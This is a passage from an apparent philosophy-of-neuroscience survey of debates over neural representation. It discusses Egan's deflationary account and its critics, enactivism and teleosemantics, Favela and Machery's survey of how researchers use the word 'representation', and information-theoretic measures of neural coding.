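The result changes from positive to negative between the fourth and fifth points, where the light jumps. Marr's function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, does the same in two dimensions, with smoothing weights that follow a bell curve.

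According to Egan, a complete theory of this ability specifies the function the system computes, an algorithm for computing it, the internal structures involved, the processes that operate on them, and eventually how neural tissue realises all this. It also includes an *ecological component*, general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. In this example, the important fact is that light usually changes sharply where one object ends and another begins, which explains why an animal that finds such changes can see objects.

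Egan calls all of this the "theory proper". It refers to edges in the world and to a structure that usually occurs when an edge is in view, but it does not include the claim that the structure *represents* an edge, which belongs to the gloss.

Reaching for a cup works in the same way. Suppose your eyes place the cup 40 cm in front of you and 30 cm to the right, and signals from your muscles and joints place your hand 25 cm in front and 10 cm to the right. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives the movement you need, 15 cm forward and 20 cm to the right. According to the theory proper, the motor system subtracts vectors, and its inputs normally vary with the positions of cup and hand.

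The gloss is still useful. Researchers usually begin with an ability described in terms of content, such as knowing where things are, and the gloss connects the finished theory to that ability. It also lets them distinguish the system's accurate performances from its mistakes. If a shadow on a wall produces the change of sign, we say that the system has misrepresented the shadow as the edge of an object, even though it has done the same calculation as it does for a real object's edge.

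### Mathematical content and the thermometer

Egan does allow one kind of content into the theory. In her example, an adding machine's states represent numbers under the mapping that makes it an adder. She calls this *mathematical content* and distinguishes it from *cognitive content*, which concerns things in the world, such as edges and flies. *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* describes mathematical content as a trivial consequence of saying which function a system computes. If part of the auditory system applied Marr's function to a pattern of sound, its states would have the same mathematical content as those in the visual system but different cognitive content.

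She compares this with measurement. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property of the room, without implying that the room contains the number 20. The comparison works because relations among the numbers match relations among temperatures, and a mapping from brain states to numbers likewise captures how the states cause one another.

She extends the comparison to beliefs. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes inside that person, and the complex need not be anything like a sentence. Orlandi replies that we can choose arbitrarily between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but not between ascribing a belief in rain and ascribing a belief in sunshine. It is also unclear what changing the scale would mean for a belief.

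Egan does offer one case that resembles a change of scale. Philosophers imagine a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is a different chemical, "twater". Oscar on Earth has thoughts about water, and his physical duplicate has thoughts about twater. Egan thinks the two contents pick out the same internal state, just as 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius pick out the same temperature. According to *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), the analogy fails because the two numbers refer to one property, while "water" and "twater" refer to two substances. But Egan compares the numbers with the contents we use to label a state, and both contents could label the same state. Her critic would have to show that Oscar and his twin are in different mental states, which is the point in dispute.

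Orlandi's objection is better: mathematical content hardly counts as content. If having it only means that a mathematical description fits the system, it gives us no reason to say that the system itself represents numbers. Egan could give up the word "content" here and lose very little, since she already holds that this content follows trivially from the description.

### The argument from the frog

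Her case for treating cognitive content as a gloss has three premises.

1. In the frog's normal surroundings, one internal state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things, and each of these would give the state a different accuracy condition.
2. Theorists choose among these contents according to what they want to explain. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment will choose *fly*, someone who studies its nutrition *frog food*, and someone who studies its visual system *small dark moving thing*.
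3. The mechanism and the ecological facts already explain why the frog usually catches its food, and why it sometimes fails.

So an explanation of the frog's behaviour does not need cognitive content, and the content that theorists attribute depends partly on them.

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan adds that the first premise would hold even if everyone agreed that the content was *fly*. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a fly, there are also undetached parts of a fly, and a frog that detected those would eat just as well. We ignore this because our language has a common word for flies but not for undetached fly parts, which is a fact about us.

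Orlandi accepts that we may be unable to say exactly what the cells represent, but denies that they therefore represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Which contents are plausible depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in. Egan agrees that the facts rule out most interpretations. Someone who interpreted a brain state as representing the Dow Jones index, for example, would need to show that it follows share prices. The two philosophers disagree only about the few interpretations that remain.

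Even there, Egan's conclusion goes further than her first premise supports. She holds that a state with no determinate accuracy condition cannot misrepresent, but a state can misrepresent without having one definite content. The brain-damaged toad that lunged at a sideways strip was wrong on all the usual candidates for what its state represented.

Orlandi also questions Egan's claim that the same kind of state could have had another content. Whether the auditory and visual states that compute Marr's function are of the same kind depends partly on whether content helps determine a state's kind, so Egan assumes what she needs to prove. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. We could add that this doesn't make it a matter of interpretation what a particular aeroplane's altimeter measures.

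### Egan and Shea on hidden interests

A theory of content that used only facts about the animal to choose between *food* and *small dark moving thing* would refute the second premise. Nicholas Shea claims that his theory does this by picking the correlation that most directly explains how the system came to succeed, meaning without the help of a further correlation. The correlation with little black things helps explain why frogs flourished only if we add that little black things are usually nutritious, whereas the correlation with nutritious flying objects doesn't need this addition.

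In her comments on his book, Egan objects that all these correlations are equally objective and that the frog exploits each of them. The explanation in terms of food is simpler because we began by asking how the frog gets food. Theorists are the ones who prefer simple and transparent explanations, so a theory that relies on this preference still depends on their interests.

Shea answers that content depends on causes, and that the transparency of the explanation is a side effect. He describes a rat that sets off from a place L in a maze, with one of its place cells firing, and finds food. The firing correlates with being at L, with being near a little black dot on the floor, and with seeing landmarks at certain angles to one another. The route led to food because the rat was at L, not because it was near the dot, so being at L caused the rat to learn the route. Similarly, a fly's being black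 does not help a frog to survive. Shea admits that it may be unclear whether the presence of a fly or of a nutritious flying object causes the frog's survival.

This is a good answer to the charge that Shea relies on our taste in explanations. But it assumes that the causes that matter are those that made the behaviour successful. If we ask instead what makes the frog's cells fire, as Karen Neander did, the content is *small dark moving thing*. Both sets of causes are objective. Shea chooses the causes of success because he holds that representations are meant to explain success and failure, but Egan thinks a theory can explain these without mentioning content.

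Shea denies this too. Correlations may explain how an animal reliably produces some outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Explaining that requires the history of selection, learning or survival that stabilised the behaviour. Egan could add that history to her theory without adding content. She and Shea would then agree about nearly all the facts, but not about whether those facts determine a single content. Shea thinks they do, in which case content explains whatever the facts explain. Egan thinks the facts are compatible with several contents, so something else has to determine which one applies.

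### Can we find the mechanism without the content?

Egan's third premise holds only if scientists can describe the mechanism without relying on content. When she summarised her book on the Brains Blog, a reader named Wolfgang objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, since one could describe the same events in the frog in purely chemical terms. He concluded that interests affect every part of the theory and that she cannot confine them to a gloss.

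Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but that it doesn't follow that the explanation itself has content in it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since someone who asks why a plant seeks the light may get an answer about growth hormone. Wolfgang's point about selection is harder to dismiss, because our interest in prey does determine which of the frog's many processes we group together. But our interest in the circulation of the blood also leads us to study the valves of the heart, and that doesn't make the valves any less real. On Egan's view, mechanisms differ from contents because the parts of a mechanism would have the same causes and effects if nobody had ever studied them.

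Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a related objection based on laboratory practice. Vehicles are hard to find among the brain's many signals. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with some variable, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat that activity as representing it. They then revise their ideas of the vehicle, the content and the function together, and may decide, for instance, that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate. Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists use content to identify vehicles, Egan cannot be a realist about vehicles while keeping content out of the theory. They suspect that she excludes content to avoid explaining where it comes from.

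In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan rejects that suspicion and distinguishes the variable from the content. The correlation between the activity and the cue is an objective fact and belongs to the theory proper. Whether such facts are enough to fix a content is a further question. A provisional content can help researchers find the vehicle without becoming a permanent part of the theory. She adds that theories should also apply in surroundings where the gloss that helped to build them would make no sense.

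Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe some piece of tissue in purely causal terms, but they think an account of the science should include the steps that led there. If so, the dispute is partly over how much to count as "the theory". Their argument casts doubt on Egan's claim to describe what neuroscientists are doing, but it does not show that the frog's state has content, because a hypothesis can be indispensable to a discovery and still be left out of the final statement of it.

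The philosopher William Bechtel raised a similar doubt about research on place cells, which he thinks aims to discover what the cells represent. Egan answers that the achievement was finding what makes the cells fire and how they help guide the animal. Michael Rescorla objects that Bayesian models of perception identify mental states by what those states estimate, such as the shape of an object. Egan replies that most of these models do not yet specify which internal structures do the estimating, and that a theory that identifies no such structures, or vehicles, contains no representations that could have content.

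### Are the vehicles any more definite?

Egan argues that contents are indeterminate and vehicles are real. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, argues that vehicles are indeterminate too. Her example is the *engram*, the lasting change in the brain that stores a memory. Some researchers look for it in molecules, others in synapses (the junctions between neurons), and others in groups of neurons.

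Mace separates two problems. The first, *vehicle indefinity*, is that a vehicle's boundaries are unclear. If an experimenter adds a few neurons to a group, it is unclear whether we now have a better picture of the same vehicle or a different vehicle, and the boundary often depends on the precision of the equipment. The second, *vehicle disjunctivism*, is that there are several candidates for the vehicle. Reactivating a group of neurons also affects their synapses and molecules, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment which of these stores the memory. They would normally settle these questions by identifying the same thing with different methods, but to do that they must already know what to look for. Mace concludes that we have good reason to be pragmatic about vehicles as well as contents.

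But she describes these as gaps in our knowledge, which don't show that there is no fact about which structure stores a memory. In an exchange below her article, she agreed that little would be lost by restating her worries as difficulties in finding causal structure. These worries give Egan a reason to be cautious about the vehicles neuroscientists have proposed so far, but Egan can still hold that vehicles exist.

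In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes an indeterminacy that would remain even if we knew all the physical facts. One example involves an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| Low | High | High |
| Low | Low | Low |

If "high" means 1, the gate computes OR, since its output is 1 when either input is. If "low" means 1, it computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are. The gate could connect two touch sensors to a robot arm in two ways. In one, touch produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves if something touches either sensor. In the other, touch produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so the arm moves only if something touches both. We would use OR to explain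 the first arm and AND to explain the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side, may determine which function the gate computes. If so, content would help determine what a system computes, and if content is a gloss, computation would be partly a gloss too.

Egan could say that the wiring, which is a physical fact, determines the function. That explains why the two arms behave differently, but it does not quite remove the problem. "The arm moves if either sensor is touched" describes the same behaviour as "the arm stays still only if neither is touched", and the second description has the form of AND. Shagrir says that the indeterminacy extends to entire systems in this way. This may be harmless for Egan. If a mathematical description is like a temperature scale, one causal pattern can have two descriptions, just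 as one temperature can be given on two scales. But she would have to give up the idea that a system always has a single function that it really computes.

Michael Kirchhoff criticises the same part of her view in his 2025 book. Neural processes are noisy, so a system that "computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian" never does so exactly, and he concludes that the description is not literally true. Egan answers that it can be approximately true, and that otherwise laptops, which are also noisy, would not literally compute either. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff grants that the model may be approximately true, but still thinks that its idealisation rules out realism about vehicles. Egan's comparison with laptops seems decisive unless one denies that there are any computers.

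### Does the position collapse?

Ramsey (2021) argues in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary views either fail to capture scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism. Egan's view risks turning into eliminativism. She says that a state is a representation, and more than a relay in a causal chain, if an account of the animal's abilities identifies it as a vehicle and assigns it a content. But the gloss is where the content is assigned, and without it, what remains in the animal looks like a relay.

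Egan accepts the last point but denies that it is an objection. Biochemistry explains life in terms of molecules that are not alive, and biochemists did not conclude from this that there are no living things. In the same way, a successful explanation of representation will end in things that represent nothing.

The comparison overlooks the fact that bacteria were alive before there were any biochemists. On Egan's account, neural states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, so it is hard to see how any frog's brain could have been wrong about a fly before anyone studied frogs. Morgan made the same objection to Ramsey's own suggestion that scientists' questions fix what a rat's internal map represents. Egan can reply that we may now apply our gloss to past frogs, as we can give the temperature of the Jurassic in degrees Celsius. But the Jurassic had a definite temperature to measure,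 whereas on her view the frogs had only a mechanism and some correlations, with no definite content.

If scientists' purposes select the content of a frog's internal states, there is also the difficulty that those purposes are themselves about something. If the purposes too have content only under a gloss, somebody has to supply that gloss, and the same problem arises for that person's purposes. Egan avoids this regress only because she does not claim to explain what representation ultimately is.

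Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, accepts Egan's reading of scientists' talk but resists extending it to ordinary life. She argues that sciences like cognitive science give only causal explanations, so the absence of meaning from their theories is not a discovery that the world contains none, and it does not discredit the ordinary notion of meaning. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, says that she doesn't want us to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures. In her view, we use everyday talk of beliefs to explain behaviour by its causes, and also to judge it as rational and encourage people to be rational.

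### Fictions, idealisations and tools

*Fictionalism* is the view closest to Egan's, and the one she is most careful to reject. A fictionalist explains why talk about representations is useful by treating it as a pretence that neural activity has content. Mark Sprevak discussed this view in a 2013 paper, without endorsing it. Fictionalism is attractive because it doesn't have to explain how neural activity comes to have content. However, neuroscientists treat representations as causes, and fictional things have no real effects. Egan avoids this difficulty because, on her view, real vehicles do the causing and only the content comes from the theorist. A fictionalist could make the same move by restricting the fiction to content. The remaining difference would be that Egan's gloss labels real correlations, which a pretence need not do.

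Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who has also defended Egan's view of content, calls his position *deflationary realism*. He thinks that scientists model brains on people's use of public representations, such as maps and sentences, and that the model is justified because it helps to explain successful behaviour in both cases. Like many good models, it fits its subject imperfectly. Content therefore has a place inside the scientific theory, which Egan denies, but not every feature of a map or a sentence needs a counterpart in the brain. Coelho Mollo still needs to say which features do. If having one definite accuracy condition is a feature without a counterpart, his view of the frog is very close to Egan's.

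In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Andrew Richmond proposes asking what the notion of representation allows scientists to do. Philosophers usually assume instead that scientists' explanations work by attributing a special property, representation, to parts of the brain, and then try to say what that property is. Richmond's approach, which he calls *methodological nominalism*, does not deny that there is such a property, but treats it as irrelevant to how the explanations work. An ecologist, for example, can explain that the loss of trees reduced the number of fish without defining "tree" or "fish", and biologists tend to think that neither word has a tidy definition.

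Richmond's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. To work out what its gears do, historians treat them as representing the heavens, and then use known facts about the heavens as a model of the gears. A pin that moves in a slot, for instance, makes sense once you see it as reproducing an irregularity in the moon's motion. Neuroscientists, he argues, do the same with brains. If a mouse reliably takes an efficient way home, the geometry of its outward journey is a good first model of what happens inside its head. Richmond is tempted to reverse the usual slogan that the brain models the environment, and say that the environment models the brain.

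On this approach, calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern the scientist is trying to model. Scientists can ignore departures caused by tiredness or noise, but they also model those that reveal how the system works, such as the tendency to see faces in electrical sockets. If a brain responded to a perfect imitation of a face, we would ask only what we could learn about the mechanism from the response, and would not have to decide whether the brain had made an error.

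Richmond recommends his approach, methodological nominalism, to deflationists because it escapes the objection that their view collapses. That objection, Ramsey's dilemma, concerns accounts of what representations are, and his approach doesn't offer one. It would be hopeless as such an account because, as Richmond points out, if a brain represented everything that could serve as a good model of it, each person's hippocampus would represent everyone else's.

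Richmond escapes the dilemma by giving up any answer to the question of whether the frog was wrong about the pellet. He thinks philosophers of neuroscience can do without one, and he may be right about the explanations that neuroscientists give. But his account raises the question again in another form, because we still need to know why the environment is such a good model of the brain. He answers that selection has often shaped brains to fit the structure of their surroundings, although it need not do so. A realist such as Shea would say that such a fit is representation when selection or learning has produced it and the animal relies on it to succeed.

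## Enactivism and proposals to drop the concept of representation

Egan accepts that brains contain representational vehicles and says that scientists supply their content. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that simple minds have any content. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery asked researchers when they would use the word "representation", and the answers led them to consider whether science should reform the concept or drop it.

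Hutto and Myin are *enactivists*, who think of perceiving and thinking mainly as ways an organism interacts with its surroundings, and less as information processing inside its head.

### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin want to explain content using only what natural science already recognises, a demand most of their opponents accept. They call the difficulty of meeting it the *Hard Problem of Content*. Covariation, the obvious starting point, is not enough. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, but as van Es said of the same example, that does not give the tree a model of its age. The rings also cannot be wrong. If a tree grew two rings in one year, only the person counting them would be mistaken about its age.

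Hutto and Myin think that natural selection is not enough to make an internal state a representation. They grant, as Mann and Pain (2021) report in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, that many internal states respond reliably to some feature of the world, tend to produce certain effects, and exist because selection favoured that combination. On their view, such a state has the job of guiding the animal's response but not of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'".

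Hutto and Myin think that genuine content needs two features that guidance lacks. A state with content can be true or false, and it presents its object in a particular way. Philosophers call the second feature *intensionality*, with an "s". It is close to what Searle called aspectual shape. For example, someone can want water without wanting H₂O. Hutto and Myin argue that natural selection cannot produce intensionality, relying on Fodor's point that the frog's evolutionary history does not favour one description of its prey over another.

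So we must either stop demanding a naturalistic explanation or accept that basic minds have no content. Hutto and Myin take the second option and hold that content begins with language and the shared practices in which people make claims.

### Directed at a fly without describing one

Hutto and Myin still need to explain why a frog that snaps at a shadow has done something wrong. They say that its snap has *Ur-intentionality*, a primitive kind of directedness. The snap is directed at flies because selection preserved the mechanism for catching them. On their account, a snap at a shadow fails to do what it is for, but nothing in the frog is false because nothing in it represented the shadow as a fly. Similarly, a key that jams in the wrong lock fails to do what it is for, even though it doesn't represent the lock.

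Without an appeal to function, we could say only that the frog is disposed to snap at certain things, and a shadow would be as good a target as a fly. Hutto and Myin therefore keep much of Millikan's theory, in which past selection determines what a signal should match, but drop the claim that the match amounts to truth. They call the result *teleosemiotics*.

Hutto and Myin still face the problem of indeterminacy. Whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misfired depends on whether its snap is for catching food or for catching small dark moving things. They can settle this only by appeal to the history of selection, and Millikan and Neander read that history differently.

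### Mann and Pain's reply

Mann and Pain deal with the two features separately. They agree that a theory of content must allow for truth and falsity, but they think Hutto and Myin have attacked only theories that treat content as correlation plus function. Dretske's and Neander's theories may fit that description, but Millikan's does not, because it relies on mapping relations.

A correlation summarises how often two kinds of event go together. A mapping relation is the match that a signal is supposed to have with the world, given how its sender and receiver evolved to work together. Suppose, for example, that each second of a honeybee's waggle dance stands for 200 metres. A bee finds nectar at 400 metres but waggles for three seconds by mistake. Bees that follow her dance fly 600 metres and happen to find another patch of flowers there. The dance is correct, although the nectar that caused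 it was somewhere else. A tree ring could not be correct by accident, because there is no rule for which age it ought to match.

When a moving dot triggers a signal from a frog's eyes to its tongue, the signal is true if the dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow. A false signal explains why the frog catches nothing.

Some critics, including Burge and Rescorla, reply that a mapping of this kind is still not a truth condition. Mann and Pain complain that neither of these two specifies what is missing. The American philosopher John Haugeland did propose an answer. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies in a place where most poisonous butterflies are yellow. A quirk of their eyes makes them also avoid a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because only the way the birds' detector normally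 works could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes too. He thought real representation requires a commitment to how objects must behave, which lets us check a colour in several independent ways.

Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might rest on functions, perhaps functions acquired through learning or culture. Millikan has a more direct answer. On her theory, the content depends on what the birds needed, which was to avoid poison, so the state means something like *poisonous* and every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterfly every time. Haugeland's argument works better against theories that base content only on what triggers the detector.

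Mann and Pain reject the demand for intensionality. In their example, Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and feels little. He is then upset to hear that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, not knowing that they were the same man. Millikan holds that Fred has two internal structures for keeping track of one man, and that only one of them connects with his memories of his neighbour. The two beliefs then have the same truth condition but different vehicles, which is enough to explain why they affect him differently without giving them different contents.

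This is a good answer for Fred, but it does not settle what the frog's state is about. "Twain" and "Clemens" name the same man, whereas *fly* and *small dark moving thing* pick out different properties, so the answer gives no reason for choosing one property over the other.

They also worry that the dispute may be partly verbal. Both sides agree about the frog's eyes and tongue, how the two evolved together, and when the frog goes hungry, but Millikan calls the signal false where Hutto and Myin call the response a failure. Requiring content to be intensional would give them something real to disagree about, but Hutto and Myin have accepted as workable a suggestion that some content might lack intensionality. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan is more radical, because she thinks that even human beliefs can lack it. If she is right, radical enactivism loses part of its motivation.

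The choice of words matters more when an animal deals with something absent. A frog can direct its snap at a fly in front of it, but a rat that compares two routes before setting out has neither route in front of it and no language to describe them. Critics call this kind of difficulty the scaling-up problem. Hutto and Myin have to explain such planning as a response without content, and the frog example gives little idea of how they would do so.

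### Surveying the researchers

Favela and Machery studied how researchers use the word "representation" and left aside the question of what content is. They sent 14,338 emails, mostly to academics in the United States, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

Each participant read about four imaginary experiments on people looking at pictures, mainly of faces and houses. The descriptions came with diagrams and a recording from a part of the brain that responds to faces. Participants then rated six statements about the activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three used intentional terms (the activity *represents* the faces, *is about* them or *identifies* them), two used causal terms (the brain *responds to* or *processes* them), and one used an informational term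 (the activity *carries information* about them).

Three of the experiments came in two versions, and each participant saw one of them.

| Difference between the versions | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| Recording from one neuron, or from a whole brain area | None found |
| Area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing when it responded only to faces; the effect for neuroscientists was too small to count |
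| Activity merely correlates with faces, or also belongs to a wider network for recognising them | None found |

The choice of words accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings in these three experiments, while differences between disciplines accounted for less than one per cent. Scientists were happy with the causal and informational statements. For "represents", the average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet a large majority in every discipline said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations.

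In the fourth experiment, a brain area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the brain had misrepresented the house or made any other error.

Favela and Machery draw two conclusions from these results in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*. They call the concept *unclear* because researchers seem to have no firm view about what a representation must be like, such as how large it is or whether it must have a function. They call it *confused* because researchers seem not to distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke, for example, is a natural sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it.

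The scenarios may explain some of the hesitation, because they leave out relevant information. If we told doctors only that a patient had a cough and asked whether the patient had pneumonia, many would choose the middle of the scale, even if their concept of pneumonia was clear. Likewise, someone who thinks that a representation needs a consumer, or that an animal must be able to use it offline, could not tell from these descriptions whether there was a representation. The third experiment counts somewhat against this explanation, because telling people about the wider network did not make them more willing to say "represents". But belonging to a network is a weaker condition than having a consumer that uses the content.

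Caution could also explain the fourth result. A reader of the précis suggested that scientists might want to know much more about a brain area before saying it has made a mistake, and Machery conceded that the data could not rule this out. He added that even a single response to a house still looks like something the area should not do.

### Reform, elimination or tolerance

Favela and Machery first proposed two remedies for the vagueness of "representation". Scientists could reform the concept by specifying what makes something a representation and separating representations from natural signs, or they could eliminate it and describe the brain in causal, informational and dynamical terms. They illustrate the harm of vagueness with a dispute about whether motor areas that become active when people use concepts are part of those concepts or only a side effect. But experimenters could make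 progress on that question without first defining "representation", by disrupting those areas and seeing whether understanding suffers.

The précis casts doubt on both remedies, since scientists rarely adopt philosophers' definitions and the word "representation" is too widespread to remove. A third option it gives is to live with the imprecision. For example, biologists in different fields use "gene" in different ways, and this looseness may help them talk to one another.

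Richmond objects that the argument for reform or elimination assumes that a concept can help science only by sorting things into kinds. Researchers who study disinformation borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers model traffic as a fluid. Asking them whether a rumour is a virus, or a traffic jam a fluid, would not show how useful the borrowed models are. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) instead recommends experiments in which researchers work on a problem after thinking about it in one set of terms or another. In a study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, for example, people assigned causes differently depending on whether they had read about a system's functions or its mechanism.

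Richmond's objection defends the use of the word "representation" better than it defends the existence of representations. Nobody who models a rumour as a virus believes that it contains genetic material. If "representation" helps neuroscientists in the same way, its usefulness is no evidence that brains contain representations. Richmond can accept this, having set aside the question of what representations are, but it will not satisfy a realist about representations.

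In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Middlebrooks (2025) brought Favela, Machery and three of their critics together for a podcast. Favela said he would prefer to get rid of the term. Egan denied that neuroscientists are confused. In her view they mean something causal or informational, and talk of representation is the gloss that connects it with the abilities they set out to explain. Researchers who study digestion have no such connection to make, so they don't talk about what the stomach represents.

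Machery replied that if "represents" were only another way of saying "responds to", people would have rated the two alike. This is evidence against a simple version of Egan's view, on which the two are synonyms, but it is weaker evidence against the view in her book, on which a content is appropriate only relative to what the theorist wants to explain. Most of the scenarios gave participants nothing to explain, so on her account we would expect roughly the hesitation they showed.

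Cao accepts that different groups use the word "representation" differently. Computer scientists, for example, call any activation in an artificial network a representation, regardless of how the network uses it. She objects only when someone shifts from one sense to another, as when a philosopher reads that there are neural representations and concludes that neuroscience has explained thoughts.

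Krakauer thinks this slide is hard to prevent while everyone uses the same word, "representation". Physiologists who study the stretch reflex find that sensors in a muscle fire according to its length, but they rarely say the sensors represent anything. When researchers find the same sort of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a task that involves thinking, they call it a representation. Machery pointed out that a search of published papers could test this claim.

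In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls the suggestion that scientists should welcome imprecision "a sad fate" for an important concept. He says that anyone who spent a week on a neurology ward would stop doubting that people have mental representations, because they would see patients lose them. But he thinks that most intelligent behaviour happens without them, and remarks that an arctic fox does not worry about what ice is. This brings him close to Hutto and Myin on animals, although he starts from patients and they start from the theory of content.

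Krakauer also says that representing happens only at the moment of conscious use, so a memory that nobody is recalling is not yet a representation. Machery objected that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris. Krakauer agreed about the paper map, but answered that the brain does not store a memory as a map. Cao's objection is harder to answer. People who fear Alzheimer's disease fear losing the memories they could recall, which suggests that we ordinarily think memories exist even when nobody is recalling them.

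### Is the ambiguity useful?

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that the term's vagueness is a normal feature of unfinished science. Neuroscientists use "neural representation" to explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory. They do not yet know whether the explanations will be about single neurons, networks or changes over time, or which features of the environment will matter. A precise definition would require them to settle these questions before they had the evidence.

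Their main example is the retina. If you press on your closed eyes, you see spots of light, because retinal cells respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that the cells represent light and not pressure, because only their response to light helps to explain vision. So researchers are sometimes confident about what cells represent, and correlation does not decide it. Many people would call the spots of light a visual error, and they would have more reason to do so than the survey participants had in the case of the house, because everyone knows what eyes are for.

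Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend some uses of the word "representation", but reject its use for professional advantage or where it does nothing to explain a cognitive ability. A reader objected that scientists cannot recognise success if they have not specified the goal, and that no number of correlations will establish what something means. The first objection is weak, because people can know that they want to explain memory without knowing what the explanation will look like. The second restates the hard problem of content. An explanation of memory might leave that problem unsolved, so further research may make the term more precise without showing that anything in the brain can be true or false.

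### What usage can show about existence

Experts' confidence in a concept does not settle whether the thing it names exists. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, while genes exist even though biologists disagree about how to define them. So experts' hesitation about the word "represents" does not show that brains contain no representations, and the large majority who said that cognition involves representations could be wrong.

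A survey can still weaken one argument for realism. Some philosophers argue that we should believe in representations because neuroscience is successful and posits them. This argument works only if neuroscientists posit states that can be wrong about the world. If most of them mean only that a cell's activity carries information, then their success supports belief in that activity and the correlations, which Egan, Hutto and Myin also accept. Favela and Machery's results make this reading more plausible but do not establish it, because the scenarios were brief and the participants may have been careful.

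## What neuroscience experiments show about neural representation

Favela and Machery found that researchers were hesitant to say whether a pattern of brain activity "represents" a face. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) suggest that neuroscientists still agree, in practice, about which findings count for or against such a claim. They sort these findings under sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, the four headings that Walker and some of the same colleagues had already used for the brain's coding of uncertainty.

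### Ripe apples

Pohl and colleagues explain the headings with an imaginary experiment. A person looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to eat each one, while an experimenter records the person's brain activity. The apple's ripeness is s, the recorded activity is r, and any other feature of the apple, such as its colour, is n. The hypothesis is that r represents s.

Three of the headings have formulas. H(s) is the *entropy* of ripeness, which here means your uncertainty about whether an apple is ripe before you learn anything about it. I(s;r) is the mutual information between ripeness and activity. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r | s) is the uncertainty about the activity that remains once you know whether the apple is ripe.

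- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r | s) / H(r | s)

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of your uncertainty about ripeness that knowing the activity removes, and specificity is the share of the activity's variation that ripeness explains. Invariance to colour is high if, once you know the ripeness, also knowing the colour doesn't help you predict the activity.

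Suppose there are a hundred apples, half red and half green. Forty of the red apples and ten of the green ones are ripe. Cell A fires at every red apple and no green ones. Cell B fires at nine out of ten ripe apples and one out of ten unripe ones, whatever their colour.

| | Sensitivity to ripeness | Specificity to ripeness | Invariance to colour | Sensitivity to ripeness, colour held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
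| Cell A | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who never thought about colour would find that cell A carries information about ripeness, and might announce a ripeness cell. The last two columns expose the mistake. Among the red apples alone, cell A fires at the ripe and the unripe alike. (The last column uses the same formula as sensitivity, with every quantity calculated given the colour.)

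Sensitivity and specificity are equal here only because half of the apples are ripe and each cell fires half of the time. Suppose cell B also had a regular or an irregular rhythm, depending on whether the person was alert, and the two rhythms were equally common. Its activity would then have 2 bits of entropy instead of 1. You could still read ripeness from it just as well, but its specificity would fall to 0.27 because alertness would account for much of its activity.

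Functionality can't be calculated with a formula because it concerns causes. Activity might spill over from cell B into a neighbouring area that has nothing to do with choosing apples. That area would carry information about ripeness and might predict what the person does, since its activity shares a cause with the decision. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the activity directly, without changing the apple, and see whether the choice changes.

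Experiments conflict on the popular claim that the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, represents number. Some of its cells respond to how many things are in view, and inactivating such cells in monkeys stopped the animals from responding to number. But in one brain-imaging study, the number that a patch of cortex responded to most strongly depended on how large the items were. Pohl and colleagues think these findings may fit together if the region represents a mixture of number and size, and represents number by itself only when the task requires it.

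The scores depend on which features the experimenter thought to include, as cell A shows. They also can't settle what the frog's cells represent, because sensitivity, like mutual information, is higher for *small dark moving thing* than for *fly*.

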